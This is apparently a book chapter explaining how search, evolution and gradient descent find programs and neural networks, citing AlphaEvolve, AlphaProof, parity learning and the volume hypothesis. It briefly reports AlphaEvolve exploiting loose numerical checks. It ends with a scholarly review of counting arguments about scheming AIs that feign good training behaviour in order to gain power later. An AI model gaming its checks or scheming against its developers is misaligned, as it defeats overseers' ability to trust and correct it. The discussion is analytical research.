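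FunSearch used about a million samples from the language model per problem. A blind search with a million trials would cover only the programs shorter than 20 bits, or fewer than three characters of text. But FunSearch put successful programs into later prompts, which changed what the model was likely to propose, so its samples weren't independent draws from a fixed distribution.

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) extended this method from single functions to whole files of up to hundreds of lines. The system uses two versions of Google's Gemini model, a fast one to produce many suggestions and a stronger one to produce better ones. It needs thousands of samples instead of millions, so it can test each program for much longer, up to around 100 hours of computing time.

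AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 49. AlphaEvolve searched through programs that themselves search for such methods by gradient descent. It started from one such program and improved it until the program found the new method.

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known result for about 75% of them and improved on it for about 20%. These figures depend on which problems the researchers chose, and every problem needed a score that a computer could calculate.

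The researchers tested which parts of the system mattered by removing them one at a time on two kinds of problem. In one version, the model always started from the original program instead of building on earlier successes. In others, they removed background information from the prompts or used only a small language model. Each change made the results worse, which suggests that the model's knowledge and the accumulation of improvements both contribute.

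The learned part of AlphaEvolve is a language model whose weights stay fixed during a run. The search generates variations, scores them and chooses which to keep, much as in AutoML-Zero, but the edits are informed rather than random. AlphaEvolve has no guarantee like that of Levin tree search, because nobody knows how likely the model is to propose the next useful change.

The flaws discussed in the last section remain a problem. When Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) ran AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, it sometimes exploited loose numerical checks. They had to make the checks stricter before they could trust the scores.

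### AlphaProof

A search for proofs can use a much more reliable checker, such as Lean. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean.

AlphaProof uses a neural network with 3 billion weights. The network takes in what remains to be proved, suggests the next steps and estimates how much work is left. A tree search tries the suggestions, and Lean rejects any step that breaks the rules. When the search finds a proof, training makes the successful steps more likely in similar situations, which improves the guesses used in the next search.

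The network first learned from general text and code, then from about 300,000 steps in proofs written by people. Those steps were far too few for this kind of training, so the researchers used a language model to translate about a million ordinary mathematics problems into Lean. The model translated each problem in multiple ways, producing about 80 million formal statements. Incorrect translations could still be useful because AlphaProof learned from proving or disproving the statements as written.

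For especially hard problems, AlphaProof generates many variations, some of them simpler or more general, and trains on those before trying the original again. The variations form the kind of training sequence Solomonoff wanted, but the system generates them itself, which OOPS couldn't do. AlphaProof therefore keeps learning while it searches for a single proof.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest problem of the competition, which only five contestants solved completely. It failed on the other two, both in combinatorics. People had translated the problems into Lean beforehand, and AlphaProof took up to three days on a problem, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

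AlphaProof's tree search follows the approach of AlphaZero, a system that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. *Policy-Guided Heuristic Search with Guarantees* (2021) notes that the original version of this approach had theoretical guarantees that don't hold for modern versions with learned estimates. So although Lean guarantees that a finished proof is correct, nothing guarantees that the search will find one in a reasonable time. Lean also can't check whether a formal statement matches the intended question.

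Later systems also propose intermediate results. Aristotle, from the company Harmonic, combines a search for Lean proofs with a language model that suggests lemmas and translates them into Lean. It produced verified proofs for five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad. A good lemma divides one long search into shorter ones, as each clue does in the tree with 1,000 clues. The system can discard lemmas that don't help.

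## How gradient descent finds good networks, and where it fails

The language models behind AlphaEvolve and Aristotle have billions of weights, too many to find by proposing complete sets and testing each one. Gradient descent starts with one random set and improves it step by step. Each step uses the slope of the error for every weight, which is how much the error would change if that weight rose slightly.

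### Turning a choice into a slope

In a list of programs, one that adds two numbers and one that subtracts them are separate entries with nothing between them. The formula x + wy includes both operations, since w = 1 gives addition and w = −1 gives subtraction. It also includes everything in between, and w = 0.9 is closer to addition than w = 0.8. A search for addition that starts at w = −1 can therefore increase w gradually to 1, reducing the error all the way.

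A neural network does this with many weights at once. Each unit, or neuron, multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and applies a simple fixed function, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. Such networks can simulate any logic circuit, with a number of neurons that grows only polynomially with the size of the circuit. The weights determine which circuit the network simulates.

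The smallest network that shows how the slopes are calculated has two weights in a row. It multiplies the input x by a to get h, then multiplies h by b to get the output y. Suppose x = 1, the right answer is 6, and the weights start at a = 1 and b = 2. The forward pass, which computes the output, gives h = 1 and y = 2. The squared error is (2 − 6)² = 16.

The backward pass, or backpropagation, starts from the error and works back to the weights:

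- The slope for y is 2 × (2 − 6) = −8.
- Raising b by a small amount raises y by h times that amount, so the slope for b is −8 × 1 = −8.
- Raising h raises y by b times as much, so the slope for h is −8 × 2 = −16.
- Raising a raises h by x times as much, so the slope for a is −16 × 1 = −16.

Both slopes are negative, so raising either weight reduces the error. Gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of each slope from its weight, here 0.01 times the slope, and repeats the calculation:

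| Steps taken | a | b | Output | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 16.0 |
| 1 | 1.16 | 2.08 | 2.41 | 12.9 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 2.16 | 2.83 | 10.0 |
| 20 | 2.16 | 2.76 | 5.96 | 0.002 |

The forward pass needs one multiplication per weight. The backward pass needs two, one to compute the weight's own slope and one to carry the slope back to the previous layer. A full step therefore takes about as much computation as three forward passes, whatever the network's size.

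### The number of evaluations

Without backpropagation, a searcher could measure the slopes by raising one weight at a time and rerunning the network, which takes n + 1 forward passes per step for n weights. Guess and check draws all the weights at random until a draw works, without using slopes.

To compare the three methods, suppose that each weight has to land in the right tenth of its range, and that 100 steps are enough to get there from any starting point. The costs in forward passes are then:

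| Weights | Guess and check | Raising one weight at a time | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 300 | 300 |
| 10 | 10¹⁰ | 1,100 | 300 |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 100,100 | 300 |
| 1 billion | 10^1,000,000,000 | 10¹¹ | 300 |

Larger real networks may need more steps. They also have many different sets of weights that work, so random draws can do much better than they do in this table. But backpropagation's advantage over measuring each slope separately doesn't depend on the number of solutions.

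Logical search has also been slow to reach the scale of modern networks. *Can you train a neural network using an SMT solver?* tries to train a network with program synthesis, which searches for a program that meets a specification. The user describes the forward pass and the error, and a solver looks for weights that satisfy that description. Program synthesis research usually deals with tens or hundreds of operations, while modern networks have millions of weights or more.

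### How far gradient-free search gets

Evolution strategies are the most successful gradient-free way to train large networks. They make many copies of a network, add small random changes to each copy's weights, and score the copies. They then add an average of these changes to the original network's weights, with changes from higher-scoring copies counting more.

This average estimates the gradient, the list of all the slopes. If the score is nearly linear around the current weights, N randomly changed copies of a network with n weights give an estimate with only about N/(N + n) of its squared length in the gradient's direction, and the rest is noise. That fraction is one half when there are as many copies as weights, but only one part in 100 million with 30 copies and three billion weights.

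In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models with up to 8 billion weights using a population of 30, which by that calculation should be useless for a large model. Their task was Countdown, which asks for an arithmetic expression that combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 for 950.

They compared the method with two forms of reinforcement learning, PPO and GRPO, which sample answers from the model and use gradients to make the successful ones more likely. Here are the results for three of the seven models:

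| Model | Before training | Best reinforcement learning result | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen-2.5, 3 billion weights | 10.0% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion weights | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

Evolution strategies did best on all seven models with the same settings throughout, while Qiu and colleagues tuned reinforcement learning separately for each model. This is strong evidence that a large number of weights doesn't by itself rule out gradient-free search. But all these models had already learned language and arithmetic by gradient descent. Evolution strategies probably worked because only a few kinds of changes to such a model matter much, so noise in the other directions does little harm.

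Training from scratch needs far larger populations. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model this way with up to 1,048,576 changed copies per update, while an earlier landmark experiment used at most 1,440. To make this practical, they generated the changes to each table of weights by multiplying two narrow tables of random numbers. A table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights then needs as few as 2,000 random numbers per copy instead of a million.

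With the largest population, the model's prediction error on new text was 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a network trained by backpropagation and 8 for random guessing. Evolution strategies can therefore train a language model from scratch, though each update requires scoring up to a million copies. The comparison doesn't show that they are better in general, because the two networks had different designs and the first used only whole-number arithmetic. Sarkar and colleagues also proved that if the random changes are small enough, the update approaches the true gradient as the number of weights grows. At large scale, then, the method mostly gets the same information as backpropagation but uses more computation.

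The extra computation can be worthwhile when backpropagation is unavailable. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses evolution strategies to score how a model's answer to a question relates to its separate answer about whether it knows. Standard training treats the two as unrelated inputs, so it provides no gradient for the relationship between them.

### When small changes earn nothing

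Gradient descent needs an error that falls along a path of small changes. The number of wrong answers is a poor measure of error, because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves every answer the same, so the slope is zero. Developers instead use a smoother measure, such as one based on the probability that the network assigns to the right answer. A network that raises this probability from 1% to 1.1% is still nearly always wrong, but its error by this measure has fallen.

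Slopes can also be zero at a point where the error is high. If the two-weight network starts at a = 0 and b = 0, its error is 36, but changing either weight alone leaves the output at 0. Both slopes are therefore zero, and gradient descent never changes the weights. Random starting weights avoid this problem.

A harder problem arises when a partly correct solution scores no better than a completely wrong one. The secret cipher key was one example, and parity is another. Researchers have studied parity in detail because its solution is simple.

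### Parity

In the parity tasks from the last section, the learner had to determine whether an even number of certain hidden bits were 1. In general, k of the n input bits matter, and the learner isn't told which.

Suppose the label is the parity of bits 1, 2 and 3, and a learner guesses the parity of bits 1, 2 and 4. The guess is right exactly when bits 3 and 4 are equal, which happens half the time. A guess with no correct bits is also right half the time, so getting two of the three bits correct doesn't improve accuracy.

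The same problem affects the gradient. With squared error, the part of each slope that depends on the hidden bits is an average of the label times some function of the input. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated, and no single function can correlate strongly with many of them. If the function stays between −1 and 1, the squares of its correlations with all N parities add up to at most 1, so a typical correlation is no larger than 1/√N.

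For 10 hidden bits out of 100, N is about 1.7 × 10¹³ and 1/√N is about 0.00000024. An average over 1,000 random examples fluctuates by about 0.03, more than 100,000 times as much, so the slope for almost every weight would look much the same whichever ten bits mattered.

Singhal and colleagues derive a lower bound from this kind of argument. To solve the problem, training needs at least on the order of

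√N / 2^b

examples, where b is the number of bits used to store each slope. The bound assumes that every example is new, that each step changes only one weight, and that training learns about the data only through the rounded slopes for that weight. "Solving" means having an error of at most 25%, with a probability of at least 5/6, whichever bits are hidden.

The bound depends heavily on the precision of the slopes. Ignoring an unknown constant factor, the bound for 10 bits out of 100 is about 16,000 examples with 8-bit slopes, 63 with 16-bit slopes and less than one with 32-bit slopes. At the precision often used in practice, it therefore rules out almost nothing for this problem. It also doesn't explain why the transformer described earlier failed after 100,000 examples. The bound is only a minimum, and ordinary training may need far more examples.

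Enumeration has the opposite strengths. A wrong set of ten bits has only a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of fitting 100 examples, so 100 examples are plenty, but the search may have to try all 1.7 × 10¹³ sets. Most wrong sets fail within the first few examples, so if checking each set takes about 20 operations, a computer doing a billion operations a second would finish in about four days.

Blind enumeration therefore beats gradient descent on this problem, but only because somebody has already restricted the search to parities instead of all programs. With that knowledge, solving simultaneous equations is even faster, as long as every label is correct. That method fails if even a small share of the labels are wrong. Researchers believe that every method then needs a number of steps that grows roughly as n raised to a power proportional to k.

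### Hidden progress

Gradient descent can learn smaller parities. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many kinds of network on problems with 2, 3 or 4 hidden bits out of 10, 20 or 30. The largest of these problems has 27,405 possible sets of hidden bits. With a suitable step size, at least a fifth of the runs for each of 15 main network designs reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps.

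The error usually stayed near 50% for most of training and then dropped suddenly. Barak and colleagues found several reasons to reject the idea that training was a random search that eventually got lucky, although it looks like one.

A random search is as likely to succeed on its first try as on any later one. If training worked this way, about 6.7% of runs, or 67,000 in a million, would finish in less than a tenth of the median time. In an experiment with a million runs, none finished that early. Runs that started from the same weights also took similar times, even when they trained on different examples. Beyond a certain point, making the network wider didn't speed up learning, although more simultaneous guesses would have helped a random search.

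The weights were improving all along, as a small example shows. If each bit is written as +1 or −1, the parity of a set of bits is their product. The example has five input bits, and the label is the product of two hidden ones. A single neuron multiplies each input by a weight that starts at 1, adds the results, and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. Its error falls as its output agrees better with the label.

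The slope for a weight depends on the average of the label times that weight's input, with the product counted as zero when the sum is not positive. For a hidden bit, this product reduces to the other hidden bit, while for any other bit it contains three bits. Whether the sum is positive correlates more strongly with a single bit than with a product of three. The averages are 3/16 for the hidden bits and −1/16 for the others, so gradient descent raises the two weights that matter and lowers the other three.

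This neuron can't compute the parity by itself, but its weights now show which bits matter. The difference between the averages shrinks quickly as the problem grows, and detecting it takes roughly n^(k−1) examples.

Barak and colleagues also analysed a network that multiplies k sums together, each containing one hidden bit. With three hidden bits, each relevant weight grows at a rate proportional to its own square, so every doubling takes half as long as the one before. Most of the training time passes while the weights are still too small to affect the accuracy. In the experiments, the largest change in any weight since the start of training rose steadily while the error stayed flat.

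These results have limits. The proof for ordinary two-layer networks assumes special starting weights and very large batches of examples, though the experiments needed neither. On larger problems, training times grew faster than the initial trend suggested. For 10 hidden bits out of 100, the useful part of the slope is so small that training would take far too long even if it progressed steadily.

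Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues later studied targets for which a network gets credit for intermediate steps. With bits written as +1 or −1, a network learning the product x₁x₂x₃ gets no credit until it combines all three. If the target is instead the sum x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, the network can learn the first term, use it to find the second, and then find the third. The difficulty depends mainly on the largest number of new bits the network has to combine at once, much as the difficulty of guessing the 100-bit string in the earlier example depended on the size of the largest block.

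### Whether training is a search for programs

Some researchers who study the insides of networks argue that training is a search for programs. They think gradient descent tends to find short programs built from reusable parts, as an ideal search through all programs would, but without needing exponential compute. The best evidence is that people have read some of these programs out from trained networks.

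One of these networks learned addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 50 gives 37. It trained on about 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised those answers but failed on other pairs. After much more training on the same data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. Barak and colleagues also saw it with parity.

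Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out in 2023 what the network had learned. It places each number at an angle on a circle and uses trigonometric identities to add the angles of the two inputs a and b. It then scores every possible answer c with

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

for several whole numbers k. At the right answer, all the cosines equal 1. At wrong answers, they partly cancel. The training data contained only sums and their answers, so the network found this method without being shown it. Disabling parts of the method inside the network damaged its answers in the way the explanation predicts.

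Networks for more realistic tasks also contain recognisable parts. In InceptionV1, which classifies photographs, Chris Olah and colleagues found a car detector that combines detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies. Those detectors combine simpler ones for curves and edges, which the network also uses to recognise other objects. These detectors resemble the library of solved subtasks in the last section, except that nobody chose the subtasks.

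Critics point out that such clear examples are rare, and that most of what happens inside large language models remains unexplained. Defenders reply that researchers may be using their tools to study the models at the wrong level. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the methods of neuroscience to a microprocessor running old video games and could not work out how it worked, although it was certainly running programs. Their result is a good reason not to treat the lack of an explanation as proof that a model contains no program, but it isn't evidence that the model does contain one.

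Another objection is that the claim may be trivial. Any trained network is a program, so finding a network always means finding a program. The claim is informative only if gradient descent tends to find programs with a simple internal structure. This is hard to make precise because weights change continuously, and there is no obvious point on the path from a network that memorises to one that calculates where one program becomes the other.

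The modular addition network was also trained with weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights and so favours the compact trigonometric method over a large table of stored answers. It isn't clear how much of this explanation applies to other networks.

Gradient descent does not always favour the shortest program. Ten-bit parity and ciphers both have very short programs, so a search that favoured the shortest program would find them, but gradient descent doesn't find either from examples. The evidence supports the narrower claim that gradient descent can find structured programs when it can build them in stages that each reduce the error. Many useful tasks seem to allow this, although nobody can yet say in general which ones do.

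### Learned learning rules and present agents

AutoML-Zero discovered learning rules through random changes and selection. In 2025, Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Nature* that gradients can discover learning rules on a much larger scale. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, one network acts as the learning rule for many agents. It takes an agent's experience as input and outputs targets for updating the agent's policy and predictions.

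The researchers trained agents with this rule in many environments, then adjusted the rule's weights to increase the agents' reward, using gradients calculated back through the agents' learning steps. The resulting rule beat existing hand-designed rules on a standard set of Atari games and several leading rules on tests they had not used to discover it. People still chose the environments and the general form of the rule, so the search began with much more structure than a list of all programs.

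The most capable agents today are language models trained by gradient descent, first on text and then on tasks with rewards. METR's lowest estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was about 11 hours, though this estimate is uncertain. With the computation used in the largest known training run, blind enumeration would reach only programs of about seven characters.

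## Whether random sampling would find the same networks as gradient descent

Guess and check draws weights at random until a draw fits the training data, which is far too slow for any large network. Many different weight settings fit the same training data but make different predictions on new data. Gradient descent might find each of these settings with roughly the same probability as guess and check, only much faster, or it might tend to find networks that random draws rarely produce.

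Many weight settings give the same answers, so the question is easier to state in terms of functions. Let P_random(f) be the probability that a randomly drawn network computes the function f, given that it fits the training data. Let P_SGD(f) be the probability that SGD, starting from random weights, arrives at f. If the two are equal for every f, SGD's only advantage over random sampling is speed. A weaker possibility is that the two methods usually reach different functions that are about equally accurate on new data.

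Knowing whether random sampling would find the same networks as gradient descent would help explain why neural networks generalise, meaning that they work on data outside their training set. A network with more weights than training examples can usually fit those examples in ways that fail on other data. Many researchers think gradient descent avoids these bad fits. Others attribute generalisation to the network's architecture, the arrangement of its neurons and connections, and expect almost any method of fitting the data to work.

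### The volume hypothesis

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo et al., 2025) defines the volume of a set of networks as the probability that a randomly drawn network belongs to the set, given that it fits the training data. The volume hypothesis is that networks that generalise well have far more volume than networks that don't. If so, guess and check, which draws random networks until one fits the training data, would nearly always find a network that generalises well.

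Simple functions may have more volume because they leave more weights free. Suppose a network has 100 weights with ten possible values each. If a function needs particular values for 10 of the weights and works with any values for the other 90, a random draw computes it with probability 10⁻¹⁰. A function that needs particular values for 30 weights has probability 10⁻³⁰, so the simpler function has 10²⁰ times as much volume. Universal search similarly gives shorter programs a larger share of time.

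The training data removes nearly all the bad functions, even if they vastly outnumber the good ones, just as it removes bad programs from an enumeration. If one in 10¹⁰ randomly drawn networks computes the right function, then among the drawn networks that fit n random examples, the fraction that are wrong on more than 5% of inputs is on average at most 0.95ⁿ × 10¹⁰. With 540 examples, that is less than 1%, however many bad functions there are.

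In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) proved a result of this kind for ReLU networks, whose neurons replace negative numbers with zero. They assume that some small network already explains the data. A larger network can contain the small one in many ways. Suppose the small network is 10 neurons wide and the large one 1,000. In each layer, the 10 working neurons only have to copy the small network's weights and give zero weight to the 990 spare neurons. That fixes the 10,000 weights leading into the working neurons and leaves the layer's other 990,000 free.

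If the large network is W neurons wide and D layers deep, a random draw that fits n examples is then very likely to have an error rate of at most about

w × d × W × D / n,

leaving out constants and logarithms. With w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, the top line is 300,000, although the large network has about nine million weights. The guarantee therefore starts to mean something with fewer examples than weights.

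Real weights vary continuously, so a random draw never hits an exact value. Madhow and Wang therefore had to show that the small network still works when all its weights are slightly off, which introduces the factor d. They also allow for some wrong labels, which the drawn network must fit too. But if a fixed share of the labels is wrong, the limit on the error is roughly W times that share. For a network 1,000 neurons wide, the limit reaches 100% once about one label in 1,000 is wrong, so it no longer guarantees anything.

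### Counting the functions that SGD finds

The theorem covers random draws but not gradient descent. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) compares P_random and P_SGD directly. In its main test, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons learned from 10,000 images to classify handwritten digits from the MNIST collection as odd or even.

The researchers treated two networks as computing the same function if they gave the same answers on 100 test images, so there were 2¹⁰⁰ possible functions, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. To measure P_SGD, the probability that training produces a given function, they trained the network a million times from different random weights, stopped each run when it fitted all the training images, and counted how often each function came up.

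The researchers couldn't measure P_random the same way, because a random draw almost never fits 10,000 images, so they used a mathematical approximation. If a network's layers are infinitely wide, the outputs of a random draw follow a Gaussian process, which generalises the bell curve from single numbers to whole functions. Formulas then give the distribution of outputs given the training data, and they drew a million samples from it.

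The two methods agreed closely. On average, SGD got 1.88% of the test images wrong and the sampled functions got 1.61% wrong. The 913 functions that both methods found accounted for 97.70% of P_SGD and 99.96% of P_random. A few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability in each case. Mingard and colleagues found similar, though often looser, agreement on film reviews, radar data and pictures of clothing, and with several variants of SGD.

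SGD doesn't sample at random, so this agreement needs an explanation. Mingard and colleagues suggest that if functions differ in volume by many orders of magnitude, a search through weight space will tend to find the largest ones. They compare this to the evolution of RNA molecules, which tends to find the shapes that random sequences produce most often.

Another explanation is that SGD's slope estimates are noisy because they come from small samples of data. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), if this noise were constant and equally strong in every direction, SGD would follow the same equation as a standard random sampling method that draws weights more often the better they fit the data. Statisticians call the resulting distribution a Bayesian posterior, which explains the question in Mingard and colleagues' title. In practice,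 the noise is stronger in some directions than in others, so the match can only be approximate.

The agreement also broke down when the researchers replaced 20% of the training labels with random ones. SGD then got 13.4% of the test images wrong, compared with 5.8% for the sampled functions. The functions both methods found still made up 99.3% of P_random but only 24.3% of P_SGD. Mingard and colleagues think the wrong labels made the differences in volume too small to dominate everything else that affects training.

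The most serious objection is that the Gaussian process used to estimate P_random leaves out feature learning. In an infinitely wide network of this kind, the hidden neurons compute random features of the input, and the training data affects only how the network combines them. Real networks learn new features, such as the wheel and window detectors that InceptionV1 uses to recognise cars. Telling odd digits from even ones may need little feature learning, so the close match there is weak evidence about tasks that depend on it. Randomly sampled finite networks that fit the data might also behave differently from the approximation.

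### Guess and check on small training sets

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) avoided the approximation in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* by drawing weights at random. This is only possible with very little data. If every labelling of the examples were equally likely, a draw would fit 16 examples of two classes once in 65,536 attempts on average, and 32 examples once in 4.3 billion. One test in the paper's conference slides used 16 MNIST images of two classes.

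Chiang and colleagues reported that, in that range, guess and check and pattern search, another method that uses no gradients, were both about as accurate on new images as SGD. They concluded that good generalisation doesn't depend much on the choice of optimiser.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and got a different result. They attributed the earlier result to how Chiang and colleagues had set the starting weights and scaled the error. With those choices corrected, SGD generalised better than guess and check on training sets of up to 32 examples. Making the networks wider helped SGD but not guess and check.

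Then Yang and colleagues (2026) used methods from molecular physics to estimate volumes on much larger training sets. They mostly found that typical networks that fit the data were at least as good as ones from carefully tuned SGD. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the amount of data explained the conflict, and tested training sets of intermediate size.

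They used networks with 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1, so every network has a finite number of possible settings. With ten classes and hundreds of images, drawing random weights until a network fit the training images would have taken too long. Instead, they ran a random walk that flips a few weights at a time and avoids combinations of training and test accuracy that it has already visited often. How strongly the walk must avoid each combination to visit them all equally shows how many weight settings produce that combination. Among the settings that fit all the training images, the test accuracy shared by the most settings is the one a random draw would most likely have.

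These results are for the smallest of the three networks. The last column is the random draw's error rate divided by gradient descent's.

| Images | Training examples | Accuracy of a typical random draw | Accuracy of gradient descent | Ratio of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 1.7 |
| Digits | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 2.0 |
| Digits | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 2.2 |
| Clothing | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 1.7 |
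| Clothing | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 1.6 |
| Clothing | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 1.4 |

Pakman and colleagues emphasise that the gap in accuracy generally shrinks as the data grows, from 30 percentage points to 13.5 on digits. Mingard and colleagues had also found that the two methods agreed more closely with more training data. But a gap in percentage points has to shrink when both methods approach 100% accuracy. On digits, the random draw made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 examples and 2.2 times as many with 600. It caught up by both measures only on clothing.

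The data therefore supports a modest version of the volume hypothesis. A typical random fit to 600 digits classifies three quarters of new images correctly, compared with a tenth for guessing, so the architecture accounts for much of the accuracy. Gradient descent still makes half as many errors as the random fit. Networks restricted to weights of +1 and −1 need a special training method, so gradient descent's advantage may differ in size for ordinary networks.

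### Width and depth

Alexander and colleagues proved that guess and check can fail completely where gradient descent succeeds. They studied the simplified problem of reconstructing a table of numbers from a few measurements of it. The learner represents the table as a product of several matrices, one for each layer of a network. The true table is simple, and in their experiments it has rank one, which means every row is a multiple of the same row, as in a multiplication table. A 5-by-5 table of this kind depends on only 9 numbers, so 15 measurements contain enough information to recover all 25 entries.

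As the layers get wider, guess and check gets worse, until it does no better than a random draw that ignores the measurements. Each entry of the product is a sum over all the neurons in a layer, so with enough neurons the entries behave like independent random numbers. A draw that matches the measurements is then no more likely to be right about the rest of the table. An earlier theorem shows that gradient descent, started from very small weights, recovers the table in two-layer networks of any width. Alexander and colleagues believe theirs is the first proof that guess and check can be worse than gradient descent.

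Adding layers has the opposite effect. Multiplying many random matrices stretches some directions more than others, and the differences compound with each layer until a single direction dominates. The product is then almost exactly rank one. If the true table also has rank one, nearly every draw that matches the measurements is close to it, so guess and check approaches perfect generalisation.

The theorem about depth applies only when the true table has rank one and the layers have no nonlinear step between them, so the random draws favour the correct kind of answer. The theorem about width requires an activation function that treats positive and negative numbers symmetrically, which excludes ReLU. It also assumes that the required closeness of fit stays constant as the width grows. The same patterns appeared in experiments that went beyond these limits.

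The width result is compatible with Madhow and Wang's, in which random draws generalise in wide networks, because their upper limit on the error grows in proportion to W. For a fixed number of examples, that limit becomes useless as the network widens. Both results fit the claim that random sampling needs more data in a wider network, while gradient descent often doesn't.

Sometimes random sampling would generalise better than gradient descent. A ReLU network with about ten hidden neurons can compute the parity of 10 hidden bits out of 100, so Madhow and Wang's theorem covers the parity problem from the last section. Under the theorem, the number of examples random sampling needs grows with the size of the network but not with the number of possible sets of bits. Random sampling would therefore learn the rule from far fewer examples than gradient descent, but finding a network that fits them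 would take too long in practice.

### The odds of drawing a trained network

In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) calculated how long random sampling might take to find a network that behaves almost identically to Pythia 31M, a small language model with 31 million weights. They started at the trained weights and moved in a random direction until the model's predictions had changed by more than a small set amount. They repeated this in many directions to estimate the size of the region where the model behaves almost identically. They then calculated how likely a draw from the distribution of the model's initial weights is to land in that region.

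The answer is about 1 in 10^360,000,000, so guess and check would need about 10^360,000,000 trials on average to land in that region.

The true number of guesses could be much smaller. A region in millions of dimensions may have most of its volume in a few rare directions where it extends very far, and random directions usually miss these. Scherlis and Belrose found that the simplest version of the method typically gives a volume millions of orders of magnitude too small. They improved it by more often testing directions in which the error changes slowly, but they don't know how far off the result still is. Guess and check could also stop at any other network that predicts text equally well, and nobody has estimated how many of those there are.

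None of this makes the search feasible. Even if the exponent were a million times too large, guess and check would still need 10³⁶⁰ trials, compared with Lloyd's estimate of 10¹²⁰ operations for the observable universe.

Scherlis and Belrose also used their method to test the volume hypothesis. They trained two copies of an image classifier with 3.4 million weights, and rewarded one of them for wrong answers on a separate set of images. This "poisoned" network still fitted its ordinary training data but generalised worse. By the end of training, its region was smaller than the other network's, as the hypothesis predicts.

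Scherlis and Belrose doubt the strongest version of the hypothesis, that training samples exactly from the Bayesian posterior. Near a solution, gradient descent removes errors much faster in steep directions than in shallow ones, so where it ends up within a region doesn't match a random sample from the posterior. They find it more plausible that training reaches each separate low-error region about as often as the region's volume would suggest.

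### Counting arguments about scheming

Some arguments about the risks of AI assume that training behaves like a random draw. Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* considers whether training might produce a schemer, an AI that performs well in training because it expects this to help it gain power later. His "strict" counting argument has four steps:

1. A model that isn't a schemer needs fairly specific goals to score highly in training.
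2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because it will perform well in training for the sake of that goal.
3. More of the possible high-scoring models are therefore schemers.
4. Other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

Carlsmith puts more weight on a "hazy" version of the argument, with only a loose premise: there are many ways to be a schemer, so we should take the possibility seriously until someone gives a reason why training would avoid it. He estimated about a 25% chance that ordinary training methods would produce a schemer if the models were goal-directed and advanced enough to scheme.

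Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in 2024 with *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They point out that the same reasoning would imply that neural networks can't generalise. A network that generalises has to give the correct answers on new data, while one that only memorised its training data can give any answers there. More networks of the second kind are possible, so by this reasoning training should produce one, but it usually doesn't.

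Mingard and colleagues' experiment illustrates this objection. Of the 2¹⁰⁰ functions that fit the training images, more than half get between 47 and 53 of the 100 test images wrong. Only about one in 10²⁵ gets three or fewer wrong. If all the functions were equally likely, the expected error rate would be about 50%, but SGD's was 1.88%. Belrose and Pope conclude that counting gives no reason to expect schemers, and they put the chance of scheming arising by itself at perhaps 0.1% or less.

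Evan Hubinger replied that a counting argument should count weight settings or programs instead of functions, so that simple functions count for more. The argument then correctly predicts that networks generalise, and it might still predict scheming. This change makes the method usable, but step 3 now requires schemers to have more volume, and a large number of possible goals doesn't establish that.

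Suppose that volume halves with every extra bit of description, and that a model's goal is a separate part of the description. A schemer could have any of many long-term goals, but each takes bits to specify. By the Kraft inequality, the shares of all the goals add up to at most 1, so the number of possible goals can at best make up for the bits needed to specify one. Schemers also need bits for the machinery of scheming, such as working out that good behaviour in training will serve their goals later. They can therefore have more volume than models with the goal the developers intended only if this machinery takes fewer bits than specifying that intended goal. If the machinery took 50 bits and the intended goal 80, schemers could have up to 2³⁰ times as much volume, but with those figures swapped they would have at most a billionth as much.

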